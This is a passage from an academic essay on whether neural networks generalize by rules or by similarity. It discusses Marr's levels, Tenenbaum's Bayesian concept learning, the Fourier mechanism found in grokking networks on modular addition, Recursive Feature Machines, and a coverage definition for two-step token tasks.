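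That example is closer to a rule than to similarity, since "the units digit of the other number" is an abstract description that many digits fit. The match can also be nearly strict. If one key scores 10 after scaling and the only other key scores 0, the first gets more than 99.99% of the weight. With different learned weights, the same mechanism could spread attention over many positions that partly match. So the verdict needs amending for transformers, which do match representations to one another. But the presence of attention does not show whether a transformer uses rules or similarity, because that depends on what it has learned to match.

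### Functions and procedures

Hahn and Chater use an example from the psychologists Scott Allen and Lee Brooks, in which an imaginary animal is a "builder" if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. One system could count the features and check whether there are at least two. Another could compare the animal with a typical builder that has all three, and accept it if they share enough features. A third could be a single artificial neuron that adds 1 for each feature and switches on when the total reaches 2. All three systems classify the eight possible combinations of features identically, four of them as builders. The mimicry argument is therefore right that a similarity-based system can reproduce this rule's classifications, but Hahn and Chater still call the counting system rule-based, the comparing system similarity-based, and the neuron neither.

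The three systems compute the same function, in that they give the same answers to the same inputs, but they use different procedures to reach those answers. The neuroscientist David Marr made a related distinction between three levels of explanation for an information-processing system: what it computes, the algorithm it uses, and the hardware that runs the algorithm. In *Vision* (Marr, 1982), he describes a mathematical formula for filtering an image, a piece of the retina and a silicon chip as versions of one computation. He says the computational level is fairly independent of the other two because it depends only on the task, whereas the choice of algorithm also depends on the hardware.

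The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned this into a standard for judging computer models of the mind. Dawson (2013) explains in *Mind Body World* that two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and have the same architecture, the basic set of operations from which the algorithm is made. Infinitely many algorithms can compute any one function, so weak equivalence does not establish which algorithm either system uses.

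The mimicry argument establishes only weak equivalence. A program that uses D to answer 2+3 must determine whether 2+3 has the same total as each stored sum. If it follows the definition, it computes R(2+3), which is 5, before it searches the memory. It then finds 1+4, which has the same total, and copies the stored answer, which it had already computed. An ordinary adding program stops once it has computed 5. The two programs agree on every sum whose total is in the memory, but the one that uses D contains the adding program and does unnecessary work afterwards.

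The two programs respond differently to a change in the memory. If the stored answer for 1+4 changes from 5 to 9, the program that uses D will output 9 for 2+3, while the adding program is unaffected. Hahn and Chater make a similar point about people. They accept that rules and similarity can produce identical classifications, but expect the underlying processes to differ in how people learn them, how easily people can modify them and how they behave under noise. Suppose someone has learned a category that contains everything that is either not red or a triangle. If the person stored a rule, misremembering it should cause errors across a whole class of objects, whereas if the person stored individual examples, misremembering one should cause errors only for objects close to that example. Hahn and Chater knew of no study that had tried this test.

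Any function that a rule computes can therefore be redescribed as similarity, as long as the memory contains every answer or the weights may vary freely. Test scores depend only on a model's answers, so they can't distinguish a rule from its redescription. The same equivalence doesn't hold for procedures, the steps by which a model reaches its answers. The network with sums clustered by total is a harder case than the program that uses D, because its "similarity" may consist only of the last step, where it reads off an answer from the position of a vector. But the earlier layers still put the vector there in a particular way, which the mimicry argument doesn't address.

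The argument also does not explain learning. R determines D, so D does not change when the task does. If the same pairs of numbers were labeled with their products instead of their sums, the answer for 1 and 4 would be 4 and the answer for 2 and 3 would be 6, yet the old D would still treat the two pairs as identical. One fixed measure of this kind therefore cannot explain how a network can learn either task from examples. Someone who wants to redescribe the learner, and not just one trained model, has to say how the measure arises from the training data. Researchers can test this much stronger claim by changing the data, for instance by withholding chosen cases to separate rule-based from exemplar-based learners.

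### Evidence about procedures

Psychologists cannot watch a procedure run in someone's head, so they rely on indirect evidence. Dawson lists three kinds: the intermediate steps a person goes through, the problems that take them longer, and the errors they make. The best-known study of intermediate steps concerns addition. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to think aloud while solving DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. One person took 20 minutes and spoke 2,186 words, from which Newell and Simon drew a map of 238 states of knowledge. They then wrote a program of 14 if-then instructions that reproduced 75 to 80% of the map. A program that only gave the right digits would have been much weaker evidence of how the person found them.

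*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that such evidence cannot help in choosing between rival computational models unless the models' states correspond systematically to types of brain state. If so, mental procedures have to be studied together with the brain. The objection is less of an obstacle for neural networks, because researchers can record and alter every internal state. They can therefore test for causal abstraction by checking whether altering a state has the effect that an algorithm predicts. But response times are much less useful for networks, because a standard transformer performs the same number of steps to produce its next piece of text for any two inputs of equal length, even if one is harder.

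Behavior beyond the range of the training cases can also provide some evidence. Hahn and Chater discuss experiments in which people learned to press a button for longer when they saw a larger object. When people then saw an object larger than any in training, they pressed for longer than they ever had in training. Copying the answer from the most similar remembered case could not produce this, and Hahn and Chater count it as strong evidence against similarity. They do not count it as evidence for rules, because a network with one input and one output could do the same by learning a single weight. Evidence against one account supports the other only if there are no further possibilities, and they think there usually are.

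Hahn and Chater are more doubtful about testing rules or similarity in general. Nearly all the predictions of either kind of theory depend on the particular similarities or rules it assumes. An experiment can refute a particular theory, but a defender can usually respond by assuming different similarities or a different rule. They therefore trust agreement among several kinds of evidence more than any single test.

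### Theories that unite rules and similarity

Some psychologists think it was a mistake to treat rules and similarity as rivals. *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (Tenenbaum, 1999) derives both from one principle of Bayesian inference, the mathematics of updating beliefs on evidence. Eight people saw one or more numbers that belonged to a hidden concept and rated how likely other numbers were to belong to it. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with somewhat higher ones for numbers that resembled 16 in some way, such as 8 and 17. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected almost everything else. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, their ratings fell off gradually with distance from the examples.

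In Tenenbaum's model, a learner considers many hypotheses h about which numbers between 1 and 100 belong to the concept. If h contains all n examples, the probability of drawing those examples from it at random is

$$p(X\mid h)=\frac{1}{|h|^n},$$

where X is the set of examples and |h| is how many numbers h contains. If h leaves out any of the examples, the probability is zero. The learner combines this with a prior probability for each hypothesis to get p(h | X), the probability of h given the examples. The probability that a new number y belongs to the concept C is then the total probability of the hypotheses that contain y:

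$$p(y\in C\mid X)=\sum_{h\ni y}p(h\mid X).$$

For example, there are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and 50 even numbers up to 100. After one example, 16, the size of the hypotheses favors "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of 50/6, or about 8. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the factor is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800. One hypothesis now dominates, so the model's answers are nearly all-or-none, as if it were following a rule. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, the smallest interval that fits is 16 to 23, which contains eight numbers. The interval from 15 to 24 contains ten, so size favors the smaller one by only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4. Many overlapping intervals remain plausible, and averaging over them makes the ratings fall off gradually, as they would if the learner were judging similarity.

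Tenenbaum also tested two simpler versions of the model. The similarity-based version treats all consistent hypotheses alike regardless of size, and the rule-based version uses only the smallest consistent one. The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, the similarity-based version for 74%, and the rule-based version for 47%.

This is good evidence that a single calculation can produce both patterns, so one cannot infer two mechanisms from people's answers being sometimes all-or-none and sometimes graded. But it unites rules and similarity only at Marr's level of what a system computes. Tenenbaum says the distinction may still be useful at the level of algorithms, and suggests that separate brain circuits might carry out something like the two simpler versions. The model also starts with 5,083 hypotheses, including "powers of two", so it explains how a learner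 selects a concept but not how it could acquire one it lacked. Acquiring concepts is a large part of what needs explaining in a neural network trained from scratch.

Pothos (2005), in *The rules versus similarity distinction*, proposes a continuum instead. A judgment is rule-based if it depends on one or a few of an object's relevant properties and based on overall similarity if it depends on most of them, with many cases in between. On this view, comparing sums by their totals alone applies a rule, because it ignores everything else about them. D then falls at the rule end of the continuum, and the mimicry argument no longer seems paradoxical, because it shows only that rules are an extreme form of similarity.

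Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, objects that Pothos defines a kind of process by what used to be evidence for it. In Hahn's example, two people learn that the letter string MSSX is grammatical and then judge MSSSX. The first counts the changes needed to turn one string into the other and decides the strings are similar enough. The second checks the new string against a grammar. Both accept it, and both can say exactly what they did. But on Pothos's definition, their procedures count as different only once they judge further strings, such as MSSSSSSX, that have less in common with the original. Pothos replies that observing more behavior naturally gives a more accurate picture, and that what counts as a rule is partly a matter of definition.

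Hahn's objection seems right for anyone who wants to know how a network reaches its answers. If having learned a procedure just means giving a certain pattern of answers, nothing researchers find inside the network could count for or against the claim that it has learned one. *Rules work on one representation; similarity compares two representations* (Bailey, 2005) offers a criterion that avoids this problem. On this criterion, a rule applies general knowledge to a single representation, whereas similarity relates two representations of the same type. Adding 47 and 38 by the school method uses only that problem and some knowledge of arithmetic, while nearest-neighbor prediction also needs another sum to compare it with.

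Hampton (2005), in *Rules and similarity*, denies that there is a real choice between the two, because similarity comes in wherever the mind deals with the outside world, even when it is applying an explicit rule. Someone who adds two handwritten numbers has to recognize a badly written 7 before applying the rules of arithmetic to it. This is an objection to classifying a whole system as rule-based or similarity-based, but we can still classify each step. Recognizing the 7 may depend on its resemblance to other 7s, while carrying a 1 does not. Hahn and Chater themselves expected most real reasoning to combine rules and similarity. They compare it to the law, where judges often decide a single dispute by both applying general statutes and arguing from the similarity of the new case to old ones.

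## A similarity-based learner that carries out an algorithm

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock. When p is 5, for example, 3+4 is 2, because 7 is 2 more than 5. There are only p² problems for a given p, so researchers can check a model on every one. They have also worked out in detail how some small networks reach their answers, and they have a learner that solves the same problems by comparing each one with stored examples. The coverage account and the algorithmic account are therefore most likely to coincide on this task.

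Similarity between the raw inputs doesn't help with this task. Experimenters usually encode a number as a list of p entries, with a 1 in that number's place and 0 everywhere else, so 3 is as far from 4 as it is from 0. The nearest training problems to 3+4 are the ones that differ from it in only one number, such as 3+1 and 0+4. None of these has the same answer as 3+4, because changing one number always changes the total. Nearest-neighbor prediction therefore fails on every new problem that has such a neighbor.

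### The Fourier method

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition with p = 113 from 30% of the problems. It fitted its training problems quickly, but answered the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. They found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Their name for the method is Fourier multiplication, after the mathematics of breaking a signal into waves. It has four steps:

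1. Turn each number n into the angle θₙ = 2πkn/p, and record the cosine and sine of that angle. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers go around the circle.
2. Combine the two angles with the standard identities

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,\qquad \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b+\cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

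3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), which is 1 if c is the right answer and lower if it isn't.
4. Add up the scores for several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

Take p = 5, a = 3, b = 4 and the single frequency k = 1. Neighboring numbers are 72° apart, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. Their cosines and sines are (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The identities turn these into (−0.81, 0.59), which is the point at 144°, where 2 sits. The scores are:

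| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

One frequency is enough when p is 5. When p is 113, the highest-scoring wrong answer scores about 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. The wrong answers that score almost as high as the right one differ from frequency to frequency, so only the right answer scores highly on all five.

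A sum of five such cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, performance improved slightly. These results are evidence about the network's procedure as well as its answers, but they don't show that every network adds this way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that compute the same sums from a circle by a different method. Nanda and colleagues' analysis has held up well, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely tracked a mechanism as it forms.

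### Looking up the answer by angle

Suppose a nearest-neighbor learner stores five solved problems with p = 5, one for each answer: 0+0, 0+1, 0+2, 0+3 and 0+4. It represents every problem by the angle of its total. The new problem 3+4 has an angle of 144°, the same as 0+2, so the learner copies the answer 2. Each of the 25 possible problems has the same angle as one of the five stored problems, so the learner gets all 25 right.

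If the learner measures closeness by the numbers being added, the nearest stored problem to 3+4 is 0+4, so it copies the wrong answer, 4. With this measure, it gets only the five stored problems right. The stored problems and the lookup rule are the same as before, so the representation accounts for the whole improvement from 5 correct answers to 25. As in the program that used D, the addition happens before the lookup, which only matches 144° to "2".

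The Fourier method ends with much the same lookup. The score cos(2π(a+b−c)/5) is the dot product of two points on the circle, one for the total and one for the candidate answer, and it is highest when they coincide. In trained networks, the output weights serve as the stored points, so it matters that Tan and colleagues found them on a circle that matches the one for the numbers. A network that carries out the Fourier method therefore finishes by choosing the closest of p stored directions.

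### A kernel machine that re-learns its features

In the example with five stored problems, a person supplied the angle. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) showed that a similarity-based learner can find suitable features itself. The learner, called the Recursive Feature Machine, is a kernel machine that repeatedly revises its measure of similarity. It uses neither a neural network nor gradient descent.

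The revisable part is a table of numbers called the feature matrix, M. It has 2p rows and 2p columns, one for each entry of the encoded input, and sets how much each entry of one problem counts when the kernel compares it with each entry of another. One of the two kernels they used was the quadratic kernel,

$$K_M(x,x')=(x^{\top}Mx')^2.$$

At the start, M is the identity matrix, so the kernel just counts the numbers that two problems have in the same places and squares the count. The learner then repeats a loop:

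1. Fit a kernel machine exactly to the training examples, using the current M.
2. At each training example, work out how strongly each output would respond to a small change in each entry of the input. Multiply these responses together in pairs and average over the training set. With J(xᵢ) for the table of responses at example xᵢ, this gives

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(x_i)\,J(x_i)^{\top}.$$

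3. Take the matrix square root of G as the new M, which amounts to transforming all the inputs, and go back to the first step.

The matrix G, the average gradient outer product, has large entries for pairs of input parts that tend to change the outputs in similar ways. Its gradients are with respect to the input, whereas those in Domingos's theorem are with respect to the network's parameters.

Mallinar and colleagues ran 30 rounds of the loop with p = 61. Each round solves for an exact fit, so the training loss was zero throughout. For about the first eight rounds, accuracy on the test problems stayed near zero and the test loss barely moved. Accuracy then rose quickly to 100%. The same happened with subtraction, multiplication and division. But the feature matrix had been changing steadily toward a pattern of diagonal stripes from the beginning.

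There is a theoretical reason why the initial features were not good enough. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzes kernel methods whose kernel is chosen before seeing any data and whose learning does not depend on how the numbers are labeled. Such a method cannot distinguish addition from a version of addition with all the numbers scrambled. The paper proves that the method needs some constant fraction of all p² problems, however large p is, before its squared error can fall much below that of always outputting zero. Networks with suitably restrained weights can learn from a fraction that shrinks as p grows. It is not known whether the limit on kernels also holds for the share of wrong answers. The limit does not apply to the Recursive Feature Machine, because its kernel depends on the training data.

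The result would be uninformative if the kernel could depend on the data in any way. Mohamadi and colleagues note in a footnote that every learning algorithm would then be a kernel method, because its trained predictor Ψ can be used to define the kernel K(x, x′) = Ψ(x)Ψ(x′). This is the mimicry argument. The Recursive Feature Machine is more constrained because it starts from a standard kernel and can change only M, using the same rule for every task.

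### Why stripes are enough

The final feature matrix has four blocks. One compares the first numbers of two problems, one compares their second numbers, and the other two compare the first number of one problem with the second number of the other. These two cross blocks are circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Each entry in them therefore depends only on the difference between the two numbers. Mallinar and colleagues call the whole pattern block-circulant.

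A small calculation shows why this helps with addition. Write c(d) for the entry at difference d. Leaving aside the blocks that compare like with like, the quadratic kernel scores the similarity of a+b and a′+b′ as

$$\bigl(c(a'-b)+c(a-b')\bigr)^2.$$

The two differences are equal exactly when the two problems have the same total. With p = 5, 3+4 and 1+1 both make 2. Their differences, 1−4 and 3−1, are both 2 after wrapping around, so the score is (2c(2))². Comparing 3+4 with 1+2, which makes 3, gives differences of 2 and 1 and a score of (c(2)+c(1))². A pair with different totals can sometimes score higher than a pair with the same total, but averaged around the circle, doubling one entry gives a larger square than adding two different ones, unless all the entries are equal. A striped pattern therefore tends to give problems with the same total higher similarity scores, almost regardless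 of which numbers are in the stripes.

Mallinar and colleagues tested this by filling the cross blocks with random circulant patterns. An ordinary kernel machine using these features learned modular addition without the loop, and did better than the machines that learned their features. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the problems also did better when the experimenters first passed the inputs through a random block-circulant matrix. They reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while networks given ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000. Networks trained in the usual way on half of the problems developed similar stripes.

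The random control shows that the details of the stripes don't matter, but not that similarity alone is enough, because the experimenters knew that the numbers form a circle and built this into the features. Designing such features for multiplication takes more knowledge, because the stripes in the learned features appear only when one puts the numbers in the order 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time and wrapping around at 61. In this order, multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their positions. The Recursive Feature Machine found this pattern from solved examples alone, which is more impressive than succeeding with features that already contain it.

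### What the theorem proves

Mallinar and colleagues also proved a direct link with the Fourier method. Their Theorem 5.1 concerns kernel machines that meet these conditions:

- The training set contains all p² problems.
- Each of the p possible outputs has its own kernel machine with its own feature matrix.
- The kernel is quadratic, and each machine fits the data exactly.
- The feature matrices are particular block-circulant ones, fixed in advance.

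Together, these machines then compute the same function as the Fourier method for modular subtraction, and a similar argument covers addition. The proof relies on the well-known fact that when a vector is written as a sum of waves, multiplying it by a circulant matrix only rescales each wave.

If the training set contains every problem, getting them all right involves no generalization. The theorem is still not trivial, because the two functions also agree on inputs that are not real problems, such as an input whose first number is half 3 and half 4. Infinitely many functions get all the real problems right but give different outputs on these other inputs.

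The theorem assumes features that implement the Fourier method and doesn't explain how the Recursive Feature Machine learns them. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the result when it summarizes the theorem as a proof that the machine learns such features. Unlike the learner in the theorem, the actual one has a single feature matrix for all the outputs and trains on only part of the data. Mallinar and colleagues conjecture that circulant features work on partial data because they implicitly represent the inputs as waves, but this remains unproved.

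Results about simpler tasks don't fill the gap. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) covers functions that depend on only a few input directions. Modular addition can be such a function, since with a single frequency, as in the p = 5 example, a cosine and a sine for each number are enough, which makes four directions. But Mallinar and colleagues point out that their kernel machines and networks didn't learn this compact solution. The features these models learned use far more directions.

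Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that two systems compute the same function, not that they follow the same procedure. Pylyshyn calls this weak equivalence. The kernel machine compares the new input with all p² stored problems and adds up the weighted scores, without computing a cosine.

### Symmetry and the cases that count as near

In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026), Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin found that the Recursive Feature Machine can fail even when it has nearly all the data. With p = 61, they trained it on every problem except the 61 doubles, such as 3+3, and it got none of the doubles right. When they removed one randomly chosen problem from the training set, accuracy on the held-out problems rose to 98% with the Gaussian kernel. With the quadratic kernel, they had to remove more problems, and accuracy reached 91%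 after they removed 200.

The explanation is that every problem in the original training set came with its mirror image, such as 3+4 with 4+3. The learned cross blocks then had only one strong stripe, at difference 0. Under the formula for the kernel's score, that stripe links 3+4 most strongly to 4+3 and gives no special weight to other problems with the same total. A double is its own mirror image, so it has no partner in the training set. Removing one problem at random leaves its mirror image unpaired and breaks the symmetry. When Tomàs and colleagues instead removed problems in mirrored pairs, accuracy on the doubles stayed near zero however many they removed.

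They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting the learner with the single-stripe features and training it on a random half of the problems for p = 29. If those features persist, the learner should get a new problem right only when its mirror image is in the training set. This prediction was correct for every problem.

This is about the best result that a coverage account has had with a learned measure of similarity. Given the features, one can work out which cases cover which and list the successes and failures in advance. Counting training examples gives the wrong prediction here, since accuracy rose when the training set shrank. But the data alone do not determine the features. When Tomàs and colleagues left the doubles out again but started the learner from a different single stripe, it got all the doubles right. They have no proof of why the loop settles on one set of features or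 another, and they note that other models may respond differently to the same split.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) takes a similar view of coverage, counting a+b and b+a as two versions of one problem. A random half of all the sums includes at least one version of about 75% of these problems, while a half that keeps a+b and b+a together includes only 50%. Coverage measured this way tracked success better than the number of examples did.

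### How much the features explain

The Recursive Feature Machine is stronger evidence than Domingos's theorem that the two accounts coincide. It keeps its training examples and compares each new problem with them, so it passes Hahn and Chater's test for a similarity-based process, which ordinary trained networks fail. It also gets every problem right, using features much like those of networks that solve the same task. Nobody who knew the rule designed its similarity measure. On this reading, learning the algorithm and learning the right similarity measure are the same thing.

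The opposing reading is that the algorithm lies in the learned features and the kernel step explains little. A comparison within the experiments with p = 61 supports this reading. The first and last rounds use the same training examples and kernel formula, and both fit the training data exactly. They differ only in M, but the first round gets almost nothing right on new problems and the last gets everything right. In both rounds the learner compares new problems with stored ones, so this cannot explain why only the last round succeeds.

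Experiments on neural networks also suggest that generalization depends on the features. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained networks to combine rearrangements of five objects, a task with 120 elements in place of the p numbers. They used only the task's multiplication table to calculate which small set of features a network should need. For modular addition, the same calculation gives the cosine and sine of a single frequency. When they confined the networks' number vectors to these features, the typical time to generalize fell from 64,050 training steps to 150. Steering the networks toward random features of the same size made no difference.

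Jeong and colleagues chose the space before training, so they did not fit it to the result. But they needed the complete table of answers to calculate it, so Gray's objection to hand-built representations applies to their calculation. The objection does not apply to the networks they did not intervene on. Most of the number vectors in those networks ended up largely within the same features.

The effect of making related problems look alike depends on how they are grouped. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, added a training pressure that pulled together a small transformer's internal representations of chosen groups of problems, with p = 97. The model generalized in 22 of 30 runs when the problems in a group shared a total, in 14 of 15 when they shared a difference, which is the wrong grouping for addition, and in none of 20 when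 the groups were random. In a companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, Howe (2026) grouped problems whose numbers fell in the same bands of ten, such as 47+38 and 41+35, and only one of 15 runs generalized. All ten runs with plain training generalized, so none of these groupings was necessary, and grouping by closeness on the number line clearly hurt generalization.

These results are hard to explain if the network only needs problems with the same answer to be near one another, because grouping by difference puts problems with different answers together. According to Howe, sums and differences both depend on the same wave-like features of the individual numbers, so a network trained to represent either one has to build those features and can then use them to add. Pulling each problem toward its mirror image, which requires no knowledge of the answers, worked in all 15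 runs and typically made learning 2.7 times faster.

Even with good features, however, a network can fail because of how it reads the answer off them. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 small networks on modular addition with p = 31. At intervals, they took a network's internal vectors and fitted a separate, simple readout to the training problems. They used ridge regression, which is equivalent to a kernel predictor that measures similarity by the dot product of those vectors. In every run, this readout reached 90% accuracy on new problems more than 3,000 training steps before the network did. During that time, the features were good enough for a similarity-based predictor to succeed, but the network still got many of the same problems wrong.

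The claim that the algorithm lies in the features also fits the five-example lookup better than it fits the Recursive Feature Machine. In the lookup, the feature is the angle of the total, so the addition is finished before any comparison begins. In the Recursive Feature Machine, the matrix M can only reweight and mix the entries of the input, so it turns a problem into a vector for the first number plus a vector for the second. Adding two vectors never produces the products that the Fourier method needs, such as cos θₐ cos θᵦ. In the quadratic version, the kernel produces these products when it squares its comparison. The addition therefore requires both the features, which arrange the numbers in a circle, and the kernel, which combines them.

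The bare fact that the learner consults stored cases explains little, but the kernel therefore seems to explain more if "the kernel" includes the formula that scores similarity. A coverage account that mentions only the stored cases leaves out what changed between the first round and the last. An account that includes the learned measure of similarity can predict individual successes, as Tomàs and colleagues showed, but it must then explain how the learner came to have that measure, and nobody can yet do this from the training data alone. Truong and colleagues suspect that the discovery of features relevant to the task is what kernel machines and networks have in common when they grok, but they have not tested this.

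Any algorithm the trained machine carries out is also limited to a single modulus. A Recursive Feature Machine trained with p = 61 has a feature matrix with 122 rows, one for each value from 0 to 60 of the first number and of the second. It has no row for 61 and no way to take a different p as input so, unlike a person who understands the circle, it cannot add on a clock of another size.

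## Coverage defined for tasks made of parts

The Recursive Feature Machine builds its own measure of similarity, and nobody can yet predict that measure from the training data alone. Chang and colleagues define a form of coverage that avoids this problem because it depends only on the training data. It applies to tasks whose inputs are short sequences of tokens (symbols from a fixed vocabulary).

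### Swapping fragments

Suppose every input has three tokens and the training set contains three examples:

- a b e gives p
- c d e gives p
- a b g gives t

The fragments "a b" and "c d" had the same result before e. A learner that treats them as interchangeable can answer the new input "c d g" by replacing "c d" with "a b" and copying t. Chang and colleagues call this pattern matching, and their definition has three parts:

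1. Two fragments that fill the same positions are functionally k-equivalent if the training set shows them in at least k shared contexts and they gave the same result in every context they shared. A context is whatever fills the remaining positions.
2. The substitution graph has a point for every possible input. A line joins two inputs if swapping functionally k-equivalent fragments turns one into the other.
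3. The k-coverage of a training set consists of all the inputs that a path in this graph connects to a training input.

With k = 1, "c d g" is inside the coverage. With k = 2, it is inside only if the two fragments share another context, such as "a b h" and "c d h" both giving q. If those two gave different results, the fragments would not be equivalent for any k. A path can also have several steps. If other examples make "c d" interchangeable with "u v", then "u v g" is inside the coverage too, even if "a b" and "u v" never appeared in the same context.

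The number k measures the strength of the evidence that two fragments are equivalent. When k is 1, a coincidence is enough for them to count as equivalent, so swapping them can give the wrong answer.

Because the coverage is known before training, we can predict which inputs a model that relies on swaps will get right. We can then test whether a model relies on swaps alone, because one that reliably succeeds outside the coverage must be using something else.

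### Random two-step tasks

To test the definition, Chang and colleagues needed tasks in which swapping was the main way to generalize. Their simplest one combines three tokens in two steps:

$$t=f_2\bigl(f_1(x_1,x_2),\,x_3\bigr).$$

The vocabulary has 50 tokens, and each function is a table of 2,500 random entries, so there is no pattern within a table to learn. In each table, 70% of the entries were marked as available for training. About 61,000 inputs use only available entries, and the training set was drawn from these. It contained the inputs and final answers, but not the intermediate result f₁(x₁, x₂).

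With 5,000 training examples, the 1-coverage already included every test input made from familiar table entries, but in practice the model needed more evidence. An eight-layer GPT-2 was trained on 10,000 examples for up to 50,000 passes, and the test inputs were sorted by the largest k for which each stayed inside the coverage. Accuracy rose with k, and accuracy on inputs with little evidence improved late in training. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about one in 50, however long training lasted.

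We can learn little about networks from the result outside the coverage. Each of those test inputs uses a random table entry that training never revealed, so even a learner that had worked out the two-step structure would have to guess. The rise with k is more informative. The amount of shared evidence can explain why the model got some test inputs made from familiar entries right and others wrong, which the usual standard cannot do because it counts them all as in-distribution.

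The definition also leads to a theorem about how much data a learner needs. Suppose the vocabulary has n tokens. There are n² possible first pairs and n intermediate results, so about n pairs lead to each result. A random training set of N examples contains any given input with probability p of about N/n³. Two pairs with the same intermediate result therefore share about np² contexts on average, and when this number is small, the chance that they share at least k is roughly (np²)ᵏ. To join all n pairs into one connected group, each must link to at least a few others. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this requires

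$$n\,(np^2)^k\gtrsim 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N=n^3p\gtrsim n^{\,2.5-0.5/k}.$$

Chang and colleagues prove that this much data is enough for a learner that generalizes throughout the k-coverage. When k is at least 2, they also prove that somewhat less data is not enough for some two-step tasks. The exponent is 2 when k = 1 and 2.25 when k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows.

They then measured how much data GPT-2 needed to reach 99% accuracy soon after fitting its training set, for vocabularies of 50 to 200 tokens. The exponent was 2.13 for a model with 68 million parameters, 2.26 for 96 million and 2.28 for 1.5 billion. All three fall within the predicted range, but this is a fairly weak test, because the theorem doesn't fix k and so allows any exponent from 2 to 2.5, and the largest vocabulary was only four times the smallest. The more striking result is that the exponent didn't fall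 when the model was made over 20 times larger.

### When one token acts along two paths

In another task, both steps use the second token. The fragments "a b" and "c d" may have the same intermediate result and still give different answers when followed by e, because the second step also receives b in one case and d in the other. Fragments are therefore safely interchangeable only if they share a second token, as "a b" and "c b" do, so the same amount of data covers fewer inputs.

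GPT-2 could not master this task in normal training, even from nearly every combination. Mamba, a network with a different design, failed in a similar way. After 36,000 passes through the data, GPT-2 reached 96%, but its internal vectors grouped inputs by the intermediate result and the second token together, rather than by the intermediate result alone.

Chang and colleagues see this as a failure to represent the true intermediate result, but the model was trained only on final answers, which don't determine what that result is. One could rename the intermediate results separately for each second token, and rearrange the second table to match, without changing any answer. The model may therefore have learned a correct procedure that isn't the one the experimenters had in mind.

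Models need less data when they write out the intermediate result before the answer. On three-step tasks, writing out the steps lowered the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76, and the exponents for tasks of two, three and five steps became nearly identical. Chang and colleagues conclude that writing out the steps turns one long task into a series of short ones.

Written steps improved accuracy on the two-path task, but not to 100%, which the ordinary two-step task reached under the same conditions. The vectors at the intermediate result also still depended on the second token. This dependence is weak evidence of failure compared with the accuracy shortfall, because even a correct procedure must bring in the second token for its next step.

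### A procedure with a limited range

In the ordinary two-step task, the model's internal vectors look much more like the steps of a procedure. Vectors for inputs with the same intermediate result formed tight clusters at the second token in the third layer. The clusters were tighter for inputs with more evidence, and vectors for inputs outside the coverage did not cluster.

To test whether the model uses these clusters, Chang and colleagues ran it on two inputs whose first two tokens lead to different intermediate results. They copied a single internal vector from the first run into the second and measured how far the second run's answer shifted toward the first's. Vectors from the clustered region shifted the answer strongly. Such experiments support the idea that the model computes an intermediate result and then uses it, although a full test requires an alignment map between the network's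 states and the steps of the computation.

One can describe this model as interpolating, because a new input lands in a cluster of training inputs with the same intermediate result, and the later layers process it as they process its neighbors. But the model also meets Hu and colleagues' standard for rule-based behavior, which requires only a manageable number of unit rules. The unit rules here are the 5,000 table entries, which together determine the answers to 125,000 inputs.

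Both descriptions are accurate because of how the task is designed. The tables are random, so shared contexts are the only evidence any learner has about which first pairs belong together. A procedure learned from this evidence is an algorithm, but it works only on the inputs the data covers, meaning those whose relevant table entries can be inferred from the data. The two explanations can differ only on tasks where a procedure could handle more inputs than swaps can.

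### What an algorithm could add

Chang and colleagues suggest two ways of reaching further, as part of a preliminary classification of how models generalize:

- Global properties of a function: a learner may discover something that holds for all inputs, such as that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum. It could then answer 5+812 after seeing 812+5, even if no training sum began with 5.
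- Reuse of one operation: if two steps of a task apply the same function, a learner can use what it knows from one step in the other.

Swaps depend on particular fragments having appeared in shared contexts. A general property or a reusable operation also applies to fragments that haven't, so either is a good candidate for what an algorithm adds to coverage.

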